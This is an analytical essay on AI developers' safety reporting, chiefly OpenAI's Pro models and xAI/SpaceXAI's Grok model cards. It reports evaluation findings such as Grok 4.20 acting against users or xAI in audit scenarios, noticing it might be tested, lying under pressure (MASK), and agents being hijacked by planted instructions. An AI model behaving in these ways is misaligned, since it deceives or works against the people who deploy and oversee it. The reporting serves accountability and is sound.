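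But people use, and misuse, the whole system. OpenAI lists Pro separately for developers, charges much more for it and advertises its higher scores, so it evidently thinks the extra computation makes a difference. The Seoul wording, "model or system capabilities", also makes it hard to argue that a system falls outside the promise because its weights are not new. OpenAI did publish some of Pro's capabilities in the launch announcement, but only those that reflected well on the product.

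Much depends on whether OpenAI's tests of the ordinary model allow for scaffolding as good as its own. In its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), OpenAI describes testing with several kinds of scaffolding and prompting, but warns that its results are a lower bound and that longer runs or "different forms of scaffolding" could bring out more capability than it observed. OpenAI was selling Pro, which is a different form of scaffolding, on the day it published this warning.

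OpenAI had also acted on this concern before. It ran GPT-5's biology tests separately on the Pro version, explaining that parallel computation can raise scores and that the ordinary model was already near the "High" threshold in its safety framework. This approach is sensible because extra computation matters most when a model is just below a threshold. It also partly excuses OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.4, since OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.4 Thinking as High in biology and cybersecurity. A better score from Pro would have changed that classification only if it reached the next level, "Critical".

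The excuse is weaker for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI explained that the earlier GPT-5.2-Codex had fallen short of High because it was not consistent enough. Making several attempts and keeping the best improves consistency, so GPT-5.2 Pro may have been closer to the threshold than the ordinary version. OpenAI published nothing that would show whether it was.

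The argument from the base model is fairly convincing about refusals, because every attempt comes from a model with the same safety training, and OpenAI's filters still check for dangerous content. It is weak on capabilities, because if attackers can build something like Pro themselves, OpenAI has more reason to measure what such a system can do, and its own version is the obvious one to test.

Mahajan and the co-author expected OpenAI's filters to prevent GPT-5.4 Pro from causing a catastrophe. They objected mainly to the precedent and to the loss of information about how fast dangerous capabilities were growing. Their post originally presented the missing cards as something nobody had noticed, and they corrected it after readers pointed out that the problem went back at least to o3-pro. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and thezvi had both commented on it in 2025. They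 apologised for not searching harder, and accepted that Pro was probably scaffolding around the Thinking model and that "system" would have been a better word than "model".

The correction makes their complaint less original, but it also suggests that the earlier comments had no effect, since OpenAI later released GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro in the same way. There is no sign that OpenAI lost customers over any of these releases. The writers proposed that one to three people at an existing organisation run a standard set of safety tests on every major release that lacks a proper system card. They named expense as the main obstacle, and their own $6,000 mistake gives an idea of how large it might be.

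### What OpenAI changed

Seven weeks after releasing GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI addressed the issue in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The card treats the ordinary model's results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, but gives separate results where OpenAI judged that the Pro setting could materially change the risks. The post may have encouraged this, though OpenAI was also returning to its practice for GPT-5.

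The separate results show why the practice is useful. On a test of biochemistry knowledge, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97%, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 39.26%. Turning on the Pro setting raised the score about five times as much as moving from GPT-5.4 Thinking to GPT-5.5 did. Both gains were far below the 30-point increase that OpenAI had set as its threshold for further investigation.

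On another test, which covered the practical knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 81.67%. Experts scored 80%, a difference of one question out of 60. The ordinary model had scored below the experts, but only when OpenAI left refusals out of the count. If refusals count as correct answers, it scored more than 84%, judging by a comparison in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). So the Pro result didn't reveal a new danger, but by publishing it, OpenAI let readers see that for themselves.

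OpenAI reported only some cybersecurity results for Pro. It said Pro was slightly better than earlier models at exploiting flaws in web applications. It skipped Pro on a set of hacking puzzles because the ordinary model had already solved nearly all of them, and it gave no Pro results for simulated attacks on whole networks. The missing network results matter more, because the UK AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5 kept improving at such tasks up to the largest amount of compute it tried. Even so, thezvi thought in *GPT 5.5* that testing Pro only where it mattered was fine in most cases.

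OpenAI also began publishing cards for releases it might once have called "not frontier". In November 2025 it issued an addendum with new safety scores for GPT-5.1, a modest update, and it later gave the everyday model GPT-5.5 Instant its own card. The GPT-5.6 card, published in July 2026, covers the flagship, Sol, and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI rated all three as High in both biology and cybersecurity, the first time smaller members of a family had received that rating.

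OpenAI also became quicker to publish system cards. Customers had been using Deep Research for weeks before they could read its card, but OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card while the model was still in a limited preview, open only to users the White House had approved, according to thezvi in *GPT-5.6*.

With GPT-5.6, OpenAI stopped using Pro, Thinking and Instant as its main labels, but the question behind the Pro dispute remained. OpenAI introduced an "ultra" mode that it said "goes beyond the capabilities of a single agent". By default, it runs four agents in parallel, according to OpenAI's release notes as reposted by Tabbit. The GPT-5.6 card shows how scores change as the model spends more effort on a problem, which is an improvement on a single figure. OpenAI also used large amounts of computation to test whether Sol had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. In an update that August,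 OpenAI said it tested capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". However, testing one agent at maximum effort does not establish an upper bound on what four agents can do together.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added a safeguard that doesn't depend on how one distinguishes the model from the system around it. The company monitors for misaligned behaviour whenever Astra uses tools in products open to outside users, at what it calls "significant compute cost". This may catch a dangerous action by a heavily scaffolded version, but outsiders would still need published test results to know how capable that version is.

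## xAI releases Grok 4 with no safety report

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published no safety report on it for six weeks. Google had at least told journalists that its Gemini report was forthcoming, and OpenAI had explained why it thought GPT-4.1 didn't need one. xAI gave neither a date nor a reason.

### A missed deadline in May, then a release in July

xAI was already late with a related document. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI put out a draft that month and said a revised version would follow within three months. In May, TechCrunch reported that the deadline had passed without one, as a watchdog group called The Midas Project had noticed. xAI did not publish the finished framework until August, after it had released Grok 4.

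OpenAI defended GPT-4.1 by saying the model was behind the frontier. xAI could not use that defence because it advertised Grok 4 as achieving state-of-the-art results. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul commitments, as Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. When Nolan asked whether a system card existed or would be published, xAI did not reply.

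Shortly before the release, an earlier version of Grok had praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts. Grok 4 also had problems, such as searching for Musk's opinions before giving its own on political questions. Within days, xAI apologised for the antisemitic posts, rewrote some of Grok 4's instructions and published the changes. It presumably acted quickly because anyone could see the misbehaviour, which was much more visible than the missing report.

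### Rivals' researchers object

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist on leave to work on safety at OpenAI, wrote on X that he had been reluctant to comment on a competitor but that "it's not about competition". He called xAI's conduct "completely irresponsible". He said xAI had provided no system card and no information about dangerous-capability tests, and he couldn't tell whether it had done any safety training. Al-Sibai reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal* that Barak named Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese firm DeepSeek as companies that usually publish such reports. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the release "reckless" and a break with the practice of other major developers.

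OpenAI, Barak's employer, was open to the same charge over Deep Research and GPT-4.1. Marks conceded that Google and OpenAI "have issues", but argued that they at least assessed safety before release and documented what they found. This distinction seems fair, since OpenAI had skipped the card for GPT-4.1, which was weaker than its best model, while xAI had skipped it for its flagship. Anthropic, Marks's employer, was less open to the charge. It had published safety documentation for every model since Claude 2, according to Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*.

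Dan Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied that it was "false" to say the company had run no dangerous-capability tests. He gave no results. If he was right, Marks went too far in claiming that xAI did nothing to assess safety. But the reply made the missing report harder to excuse, because a company that has run the tests has already done most of the work for a system card.

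Criticism from rivals has some advantages as a sanction. Barak and Marks knew what a competent report contains and could speak with authority about what other developers did. But such criticism is easy to dismiss as self-interested, and neither researcher could do more than embarrass xAI. The visible effect in July was Hendrycks's denial, which at least put on record that there were results to publish.

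### What xAI disclosed about Grok 4

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) carries the date 20 August, 42 days after the release. That is nearly twice as long as Google took to publish its first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

xAI divided its tests into three groups. The first covered misuse: whether the model refuses thousands of criminal requests in six languages, carries out malicious tasks as an agent, or lets an attacker hijack it. The second covered tendencies such as lying, flattery and political bias. The third covered knowledge that could help with weapons or hacking.

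The biology results were the most worrying, as xAI acknowledged. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory work with viruses, Grok 4 scored 60% through xAI's API and 71% on the web, against 22% for human experts. xAI responded with filters that block detailed help with biological and chemical weapons. It didn't say when it switched them on, so readers can't tell whether the public used the model without them in July.

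The card doesn't settle the argument between Marks and Hendrycks either. xAI reported results for the versions "now available" in August, after it had changed the model's instructions, and credited those instructions with much of the model's good behaviour. It did not say that it had run the tests before release, although it did in two cards soon afterwards, for Grok Code Fast 1 and for a cheaper version of Grok 4 (*Grok 4 Fast Model Card*, 2025). The omission may mean that xAI had not run the tests on Grok 4 before release, but it could just be loose drafting.

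xAI did not test for radiological or nuclear capabilities, arguing that governments restrict the relevant information and materials. It cited outside testing as evidence that Grok 4 was worse at hacking than a human professional, but did not name the testers or give their figures. It also gave no separate results for Grok 4 Heavy, released the same day as Grok 4. systems-analysis.ru's *Grok (xAI)* describes Heavy as a version that runs several lines of reasoning in parallel, so it raises the same question as OpenAI's Pro models.

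### Grok Code Fast 1 and the new framework

Within weeks, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, a site that tracks developers' safety practices, found that xAI had broken its own August framework by releasing a programming model, Grok Code Fast 1. The Information, a technology news site, reported the finding after California's governor signed SB 53.

The breach very probably concerned honesty, which xAI measures with MASK, a benchmark of 1,000 questions. Testers put the model in a situation where lying is useful, then ask for its belief in a neutral setting and compare the two answers. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model holds a consistent belief but contradicts it under pressure. The December 2025 version of xAI's framework required a rate below 50% for deployment (xAI, 2025). Grok 4 had met that limit, with a rate of 43%. If the August version set the same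 limit, Grok Code Fast 1 far exceeded it, at 71.9%.

In its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), xAI reported this figure but wrote that it raised no serious concerns, because the company did not expect people to use a coding model widely as a general assistant. Earlier in the card, xAI wrote that the model can be used as a general-purpose chat model, and gave this as the reason for running most of the Grok 4 tests on it. The card mentions neither the framework nor its limit.

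Stein-Perlman accused xAI of violating the policy "quietly", which is fair in that xAI didn't point out the conflict. But he could make the accusation only because xAI had published both a limit and a score, and a company that published neither would have avoided it.

A limit of 1 in 2 is also very lenient. A model could lie on 49% of the questions and still qualify for release.

### From Grok 4.20 to Grok 4.5

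xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), dated 7 April 2026, was its fullest account of how a model might escape its operators' control. xAI used an automated audit that places the model in invented scenarios and records how often it misbehaves. In one set, the model learned that the people it worked for were doing something appalling, such as deliberately flooding a village, and the auditors checked whether it acted against them without being asked. It acted against users in 14% of the relevant scenarios and against xAI in 4%, less often than earlier models in both cases. In about 9% of audits it remarked that it might be in a test, and xAI warned that it could also have suspected this without saying so.

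When its instructions encouraged misuse, Grok 4.20 cooperated in 32% of cases, twice the rate for Grok 4. xAI again withheld the names and findings of its outside testers. It also tested the model's knowledge of weapons and hacking only in the ordinary mode, although the model could run as a team of agents.

The next flagship card, for Grok 4.5, was quite different. SpaceX had bought xAI in February 2026, and the company took the name SpaceXAI in July, when it released the model. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) states in its introduction that "the primary purpose of this model card is to detail the capabilities" and so show where the model is most useful. Coding benchmarks come first, while safety and cybersecurity take up about eight of the 22 pages. Many of the tests get a sentence or two of description and a single number.

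The following table shows what the company reported in each card:

| Result in the model's own card | Grok 4 | Grok Code Fast 1 | Grok 4.20 | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious tasks carried out as an agent (AgentHarm) | 14% | 17% | 30% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Successful hijacking attacks (AgentDojo) | 2% | 27% | 33% | Not reported | Not reported |
| Dishonesty under pressure (MASK) | 43% | 72% | 27%, modified test | 0.67%, new grading | 1.90%, new grading |
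| Sabotage against users | Not reported | Not reported | 14% | Not reported | Not reported |

The first two rows matter most. Scores on both agent tests had been getting worse, and most recently a third of hijacking attempts succeeded. SpaceXAI then dropped both tests from the card of a model it was selling mainly for coding and agentic work, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Those two figures are more useful than most of the others to someone who connects Grok to a company's email or code. SpaceXAI may have had an innocent reason, since it had built its own hacking benchmark and reported a low success rate for jailbreaks, but neither replaces a test of whether instructions hidden in a web page or email can take over the agent.

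The apparent improvement in honesty is hard to interpret because SpaceXAI changed the grading so that obvious role-playing no longer counts as lying. The correction is reasonable, but it means the 0.67% score can't be compared with earlier scores or with the limit xAI set for the original test.

SpaceXAI also described the model's knowledge of biological and chemical weapons as "sub-threshold" without stating a threshold, and the December framework doesn't include one. For biology, the framework requires the model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions, but it doesn't limit how much the model knows. Unless SpaceXAI has since added a knowledge threshold, "sub-threshold" has no definite meaning.

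The revised *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 20 July, raises doubts about how carefully SpaceXAI checked its figures. In the first version, SpaceXAI gave a rival model, Claude Opus 4.8, a score of 0.0% for reproducing software vulnerabilities because the model had refused every task. In the revision, SpaceXAI used the 78.1% score from Anthropic's own card. SpaceXAI left two scores for weapons-related knowledge unchanged, but now said it had measured them without safeguards rather than with them. It also replaced the results of a search test with numbers identical to those for a different benchmark, apparently by mistake.

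In both versions, SpaceXAI promised that it would "never silently downgrade intelligence" or fall back to other models. The promise seems to be aimed at Anthropic's June disclosure that it had limited Claude Fable 5 on some requests. If so, a competitor was using Anthropic's openness to promote its own product within five weeks.

### Grok 4.6 and 4.7

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) was somewhat better. It cited the company's safety framework again and reported several results that had worsened since Grok 4.5, including those on dishonesty and responses to people in a mental health crisis. SpaceXAI said that outside evaluators had tested a version without safeguards and confirmed its findings on hacking, but it didn't name the evaluators. It did thank 14 organisations for running benchmarks, most of which measured how well the model works. The agent tests and sabotage audit were still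 missing, and SpaceXAI dropped a political bias test that it had reported for Grok 4.5.

The surviving copy of the card is a revision from 17 August, in which SpaceXAI corrected its figures for hacking requests, self-harm and dishonesty. Anyone who relied on the original used wrong numbers for some of the most important safety tests.

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on 21 September 2026 and made its safety claims in two paragraphs of a launch post, *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026). They describe new safeguards, a leading score on a biosafety benchmark, and a 3.3% rate of letting through risky hacking requests. The post does not link to a model card, and it is unclear whether SpaceXAI published one elsewhere. The results for Grok 4.6 are a poor substitute because Grok 4.7 uses a new, larger base model. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026), a trade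 press article, repeated the benchmark claims and did not mention a model card.

### Were the cards late or missing?

Forkast, a news site, reported that Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 had both shipped without model cards. That was true of Grok 4.5 at launch, but SpaceXAI later published a card for it, dated 14 July. Users of the Cursor programming tool had received the model on 8 July, and the wider public a day later.

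The claim about Grok 4.6 looks wrong. Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) appeared on 13 August, and the card is dated 12 August. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reports that the company released the model that same day. The card may have gone online after that date, so Forkast may have checked before it was available. The revision date limits any delay to five days.

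| Model | Public release | Date on card | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 28 August 2025 | 26 August 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.20 | Before 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Unknown |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None, or at most 5 days |
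| Grok 4.7 | 21 September 2026 | No card linked at launch | Not known |

The table omits some releases, such as Grok 4.3. The date for Grok 4.1 comes from xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and Longterm Wiki's copy of the company's news page. xAI wrote in the Grok 4.20 card that the model was already available in its apps. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* page gives 14 April as the release date, a week after the card, so Google's business customers would have had the card before they could use the model, but users of xAI's apps would not.

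### Why xAI started publishing

The timing is consistent with peer criticism having prompted xAI's first model card, which came 34 days after Nolan's article quoted Marks and Hendrycks. But xAI had been promising a framework since February and organised the card around it, so it may have been preparing both documents before anyone complained.

Customers may also have prompted xAI to publish its card. Microsoft warns on the *Grok 4* page of its Azure cloud service that its own tests found the model less aligned than others it offered, and it refers readers to the card. The card was evidently useful to a company reselling Grok, but that doesn't show that Microsoft asked for it.

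SB 53 can't have obliged xAI to publish its first model cards. The governor signed the law on 29 September 2025, after xAI had published cards for Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast, and it took effect in January 2026, after the card for Grok 4.1. xAI might have acted in anticipation, since the bill was already before the legislature that summer. The law much more clearly influenced xAI's framework. xAI updated it on 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect, and added a statement that it complied with the law, though it still wrote only that it "may publish" its test results.

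Of the possible explanations for the Grok 4 card, EU regulation has the best support in xAI's own words. The EU's rules for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, 18 days before the date on the card, and xAI wrote in the card that it covered versions available to customers "including in the EU". xAI would have had little reason to mention the EU if it were not considering its obligations there. However, models already on sale had until 2027 to comply, and xAI signed only part of the accompanying code of practice.

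A legal duty under SB 53 can't explain xAI's decision in 2025, because the law was not yet in force. Criticism, customers and European rules all bore on xAI within the same six weeks, so the dates don't show how much each contributed, and xAI has not explained its decision. xAI published the model card for Grok 4.1 on time, before SB 53 was in force, but published those for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 late, after it took effect. This counts against a simple account in which the law replaced embarrassment as xAI's reason to publish.

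Legal deadlines may still have helped with Grok 4.6. European law requires a public summary of a model's training data, and SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) has an update for Grok 4.6 dated 12 August, the day the model went on sale in the EU. Because the summary covers training data, the requirement gave SpaceXAI no reason to restore the sabotage audit or the agent tests to its safety report.

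## How customers, cloud hosts and app stores treated Grok

Several cloud hosts, app stores and large customers delayed Grok, warned about it or threatened to remove it because of output that people could see or their own tests. There is no public record of any cloud host, app store or large customer turning it away because xAI had not published a safety report.

| Date | Response | Apparent trigger |
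|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | Microsoft holds Grok 4 back for testing, then sells it with a warning | Pro-Hitler posts and Microsoft's own tests |
| September 2025 | Senator Warren questions xAI's Pentagon contract | Antisemitic posts, data access, possible favouritism |
| January 2026 | Apple threatens to remove Grok from its store | Sexualised images of real people |
| February 2026 | Microsoft adds a safety prompt that customers can't turn off | Its own tests |
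| February and March 2026 | Senators object to Grok on Pentagon networks | Antisemitic output and sexualised images |
| July 2026 | Cursor adds safeguards to Grok 4.5 | The model's hacking ability |
| November 2026 | OpenAI ends Cursor's direct access to its models | SpaceX's purchase of Cursor |
| November and December 2026 | Three US states sue over Grok | Sexualised images |

### Microsoft's tests and terms

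Microsoft normally offers new OpenAI models on its Azure cloud service as soon as they come out. But it spent July 2025 red teaming Grok 4 (attacking it to find weaknesses) and let only selected customers try it, according to Dataconomy (2025), citing The Verge. Grok's pro-Hitler posts had reportedly caused considerable concern inside Microsoft while it was preparing to host the new model.

Microsoft began offering Grok 4 more widely in September, a few weeks after xAI published the model's card. Microsoft may have privately told xAI to publish the card first, but it has not described any such condition. In its launch post, Microsoft wrote that it had worked with xAI for about a month and that the model had gone through "a suite of safety tests and compliance checks". Microsoft also turned on its own content filter by default.

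Microsoft's terms became stricter with later Grok models. For Grok 4, it only advised customers to use the filter and add safety instructions. In February 2026 it added Grok 4.1 Fast with a safety prompt that customers could not disable (Moneypenny, 2026, *Grok 4.0 Goes GA in Microsoft Foundry and Grok 4.1 Fast Arrives*). For the next model, Grok 4.20, Microsoft made both the filter and the safety instructions compulsory, and warned in its *grok-4-20-reasoning* listing that these "will probably not mitigate all the risks". It rated Grok 4.20 as less safe and more vulnerable to jailbreaks than the other models it had tested and sold directly. Microsoft's *grok-4.3* listing has the same warning about a later model.

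Sellers rarely publish such blunt warnings about products they offer. The warning and the delay of about two months presumably cost xAI some business, apparently unlike the complaints of rival researchers. But xAI probably couldn't have avoided either by publishing its model card sooner, because Microsoft was worried about how the model behaved. Microsoft kept adding Grok models, including in the weeks after the image scandal of January 2026.

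### Google Cloud and Cursor

Google Cloud gives safety much less prominence than Microsoft does. Its product page for Grok 4.20 lists release dates, usage limits and supported inputs, and links to a model card in its catalogue, Model Garden. The page itself has no safety results and no warning like Microsoft's. A customer comparing the two product pages could easily think Google's version was safer, although both companies sell xAI's model.

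The programming tool Cursor helped develop Grok 4.5, so the precautions it reported were not those of an outside customer. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* says that Cursor trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI, using trillions of tokens of data from Cursor's users. When the model came out on 8 July 2026, six days before the date on its model card, Cursor said it had added "new safeguards reflecting the model's cybersecurity capabilities".

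Cursor was also not commercially independent. By mid-June, its parent company, Anysphere, had signed a binding agreement to sell itself to SpaceX (Dina, 2026, *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official*). The sale took effect on 14 August (Nordqvist, 2026, *SpaceX completes all-stock Cursor acquisition at $60 billion implied value*), so Cursor was still a separate company in July, although some press coverage described the purchase as complete. Its safeguards show what a co-developer thought the model needed, but they are poor evidence of what an ordinary customer would demand.

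OpenAI responded to SpaceX's purchase of Cursor by deciding to end Cursor's direct use of its models on 12 November 2026, according to the market research firm IDC (2026). Cursor also lost its contractual right to future OpenAI models, though developers could still connect to OpenAI's models through Cursor with their own accounts. IDC describes the decision as a competitive move. This suggests that AI companies are willing to refuse business that would benefit a competitor.

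### The US government as a customer

The Defense Department chose xAI when Grok 4 had no published safety report. In July 2025, it announced agreements with xAI and rivals including Anthropic, according to the federal technology news site FedScoop. The xAI contract was worth up to $200 million. The department may have seen xAI's test results in private, but the lack of a public report did not stop it from making the agreement.

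Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, challenged the contract that September. In *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok”* (2025), she objected mainly to Grok's misinformation and antisemitic posts, xAI's access to sensitive government data, and the possibility that Musk had benefited improperly from his time in government. According to *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* (2025), an article reposted under her name, Warren also cited reports that xAI was a late addition and lacked the usual record of a defence contractor. She asked who would be accountable if the Grok programme failed.

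The Pentagon then expanded its use of Grok. By February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced that Grok would run inside the department's network alongside Google's AI. Senator Ossoff (2026) and others objected in a letter to Hegseth, citing reports of Holocaust denial, racist output and deepfake pornography of children. A month later, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked whether the department had required any fixes to Grok's safety and security problems. Her question suggests that any such requirements were not public.

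Civilian agencies buy software through the General Services Administration (GSA), which seems to have checked Grok more carefully. Wired reported that an earlier deal with xAI had collapsed, and two of its sources blamed Grok's offensive output. GSA replied that a model's absence from its offerings "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination", according to FedScoop. GSA's safety team then tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 for systematic bias and tried to find the cause of their safety problems. An official told FedScoop that the agency decided, based on the results, that Grok 4 was usable within the team's guidelines.

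In September 2025, GSA (2025) announced that federal agencies could have Grok for 42 cents each. GSA still lists that price, which is available until March 2027. The list includes prices, eligibility and ordering instructions, but has no column for safety documents. Because the price is so low, an agency's decision to take Grok reveals very little about how much the agency values safety evidence.

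GSA is the best example of a customer that did its own testing, but it tested for the kind of problem that news outlets had already reported. It also has the staff and bargaining power to demand access that a small company would not get.

### The sexualised images of January 2026

In early January 2026, people on X used Grok to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualised images. Ars Technica's *Apps like Grok are explicitly banned under Google’s rules* (2026) reports that xAI had recently weakened its restrictions on image generation. Grok produced an estimated 3 million such images in 11 days, about 23,000 of them of children, according to the privacy group EPIC.

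On 9 January the Democratic senators Ron Wyden, Ed Markey and Ben Ray Luján asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until Musk dealt with the problem. They gave the companies two weeks to reply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States Senators sent letter to Apple and Google*. Apple and Google defend their control over apps, in public and in court, by saying that their stores are safer than direct downloads. The senators argued that leaving Grok up would undermine that defence, according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*. They also pointed out that the stores had quickly removed apps that let users report immigration enforcement after government officials complained.

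Five days later, a coalition of 28 advocacy groups made a similar demand of Google in UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women's Rights Organizations* (2026). The groups said Grok violated Google's existing rule on restricted content.

Apple secretly used its existing rules to act against X and Grok. It found that both apps broke its guidelines and demanded a plan for moderating content. It rejected a first fix because the "changes didn't go far enough". It later accepted a revised version of X but told xAI that Grok could still be removed from the store. Apple approved a later version of Grok after further changes. It described all this in a letter to the three senators on 30 January. The letter became public only in April, when NBC News obtained it, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*.

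During the same weeks, xAI limited image editing to paying subscribers, restricted edits to pictures of real people, and blocked image generation in some places. MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* (2026) attributes the changes to Apple. That may overstate Apple's role, since the main evidence is its own letter and, as CyberScoop reported, British and European regulators were moving towards investigations at the time. NBC found that the number of sexualised images on X had fallen a good deal, but some users could still get them by changing their prompts.

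Even so, Apple's threat was probably the most effective use of commercial leverage against xAI. Apple controlled access to the App Store, which xAI needed, had a written rule to cite, and could check compliance by testing the app. None of this depended on a safety report. Because Apple kept the threat private, other developers could not learn from it until three months later.

Google seems to have done less. Ars Technica noted on 12 January that Grok was still in the Play Store despite rules that plainly banned it, and Google has not disclosed an ultimatum like Apple's. Sherman (2026) writes in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that both companies still offered Grok in December 2026. Sherman, a campaign director at UltraViolet, is arguing for legal action against the stores. She notes that Apple changed its wording in October to explicitly ban apps with hidden undressing features,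 which its rules had already prohibited.

The three senators wrote to both stores again in November 2026, this time about undressing apps in general. Some developers were adding the banned features in updates after their apps had passed review, according to Senator Ron Wyden's *Wyden, Markey, Lujan Question Tech Companies Over Proliferation of ‘Nudify’ Apps* (2026). A store that asked for a safety report only once could also miss later changes, because an AI company can replace the model behind an app without changing the app on the user's phone.

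Courts may impose larger penalties than the app stores did. California's attorney general opened an investigation into xAI over the images, and Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX in November 2026. On 1 December New Mexico sued SpaceX, xAI, X and Musk personally. The state alleges that they ignored years of warnings and that Grok made sexual images of real children living there, according to MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk and xAI over Grok child abuse images* (2026). These cases concern what Grok produced, so they would have been brought even if xAI had published every model card on time.

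### Do customers not care, or do they trust the host?

There is very little direct evidence of how businesses use system cards. Researchers don't seem to have published a survey on whether a card, or the lack of one, changed a purchase, and no insurer appears to have publicly made a card a condition of cover. Companies may ask for cards in procurement questionnaires, but they seldom publish the questionnaires. The closest measurement is the finding that model cards have a moderate effect on downloads from Hugging Face, but downloading a free model is a much smaller decision than signing a company-wide contract.

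Customers may care about safety reports and still buy Grok. A company that buys it through Azure, for example, might reasonably skip xAI's model card because it expects Microsoft to have checked the model. Treating buyers as inattentive would then be too pessimistic, since one attentive host could check the model for thousands of customers.

In February 2026, five months after Microsoft's warning about Grok 4, Moneypenny wrote that customer interest and usage had "continued to build". This suggests that customers may not have relied on Microsoft's checks, since the warning should have put some of them off, but the evidence is weak. The post was promotional and gave no figures, and usage might have grown faster without the warning. Some customers may also have decided that the content filter dealt with the problem.

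Relying on the host would in any case leave large gaps. Models that Microsoft doesn't sell directly, including Anthropic's and open models from Hugging Face, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", according to its documentation. Microsoft tells customers to run their own tests, whichever kind of model they buy. The tools it offers them check for hateful, sexual and violent content, self-harm, jailbreaks and copyrighted material. A bank could use these tools to test whether a chatbot will insult its customers, but not whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon.

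Hosts and customers therefore have some reason to check for harms that would embarrass them or break their own rules, and Microsoft, Apple and GSA did so. There is no record of comparable checks for dangers that would fall mainly on other people, and a published report matters most for those dangers.

Grok's scandals make it hard to tell what customers thought of its missing report, because they had so much else to react to. GPT-4.1 is a clearer case because it had no system card and no comparable scandal. Developers adopted it readily, but they may have been trusting OpenAI's reputation, an advantage a less familiar company would not have.

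## DeepSeek, Meta and the effect of one developer's silence on the others

If customers overlook a missing safety report, rival developers may conclude that they can stop publishing too. The Chinese company DeepSeek gave them an early example in January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model that came close to the best American ones. R1 was open-weight, meaning anyone could download and run it. The accompanying paper explained the training at length but included little about safety. It described a final round of training meant to make the model helpful and harmless, after which R1 began refusing some factual questions in Chinese. It reported no results on whether R1 could help with weapons or cyberattacks.

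### What a journal and outside testers added

In September 2025, the journal *Nature* published a revised version of the paper. After comments from reviewers, DeepSeek had added safety benchmark results, including tests in several languages and against jailbreaks. It rated the model's safety as moderate on its own, roughly level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and as better with the filters on DeepSeek's service. The tests mostly measured what the model would refuse, not how much it could help a capable attacker.

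The revision came 240 days after the release, compared with 42 days for xAI's Grok 4. Still, *Nature* is a rare example of an outside body getting safety results from a developer that had released a model without them. DeepSeek wanted to publish in the journal, and the reviewers could ask for more information before publication. Few developers submit their flagship models to journals, so this won't work often.

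The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, filled part of the gap that same month with NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which covers performance, cost, security, censorship and adoption. CAISI found that agents running on R1-0528, an updated version from May, were 12 times more likely than American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. BABL AI's *U.S. Evaluation Finds China’s DeepSeek AI Models Lagging, Risky* reports that R1-0528 complied with 94% of malicious requests in CAISI's jailbreaking tests, compared with 8% for the American models.

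These results are better than a system card in one respect, because CAISI ran the same tests on competing models. But R1-0528 had been public for four months by then, and nobody can recall weights already downloaded. CAISI is also not neutral. Its duties, as NIST lists them, include guarding against foreign regulation of American technology and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. Those duties may well have influenced which companies and topics CAISI chose, but they don't make the measurements wrong, and other researchers can download the model and check them. CAISI has since assessed GLM-5.2, a model from Z.ai, which signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu.

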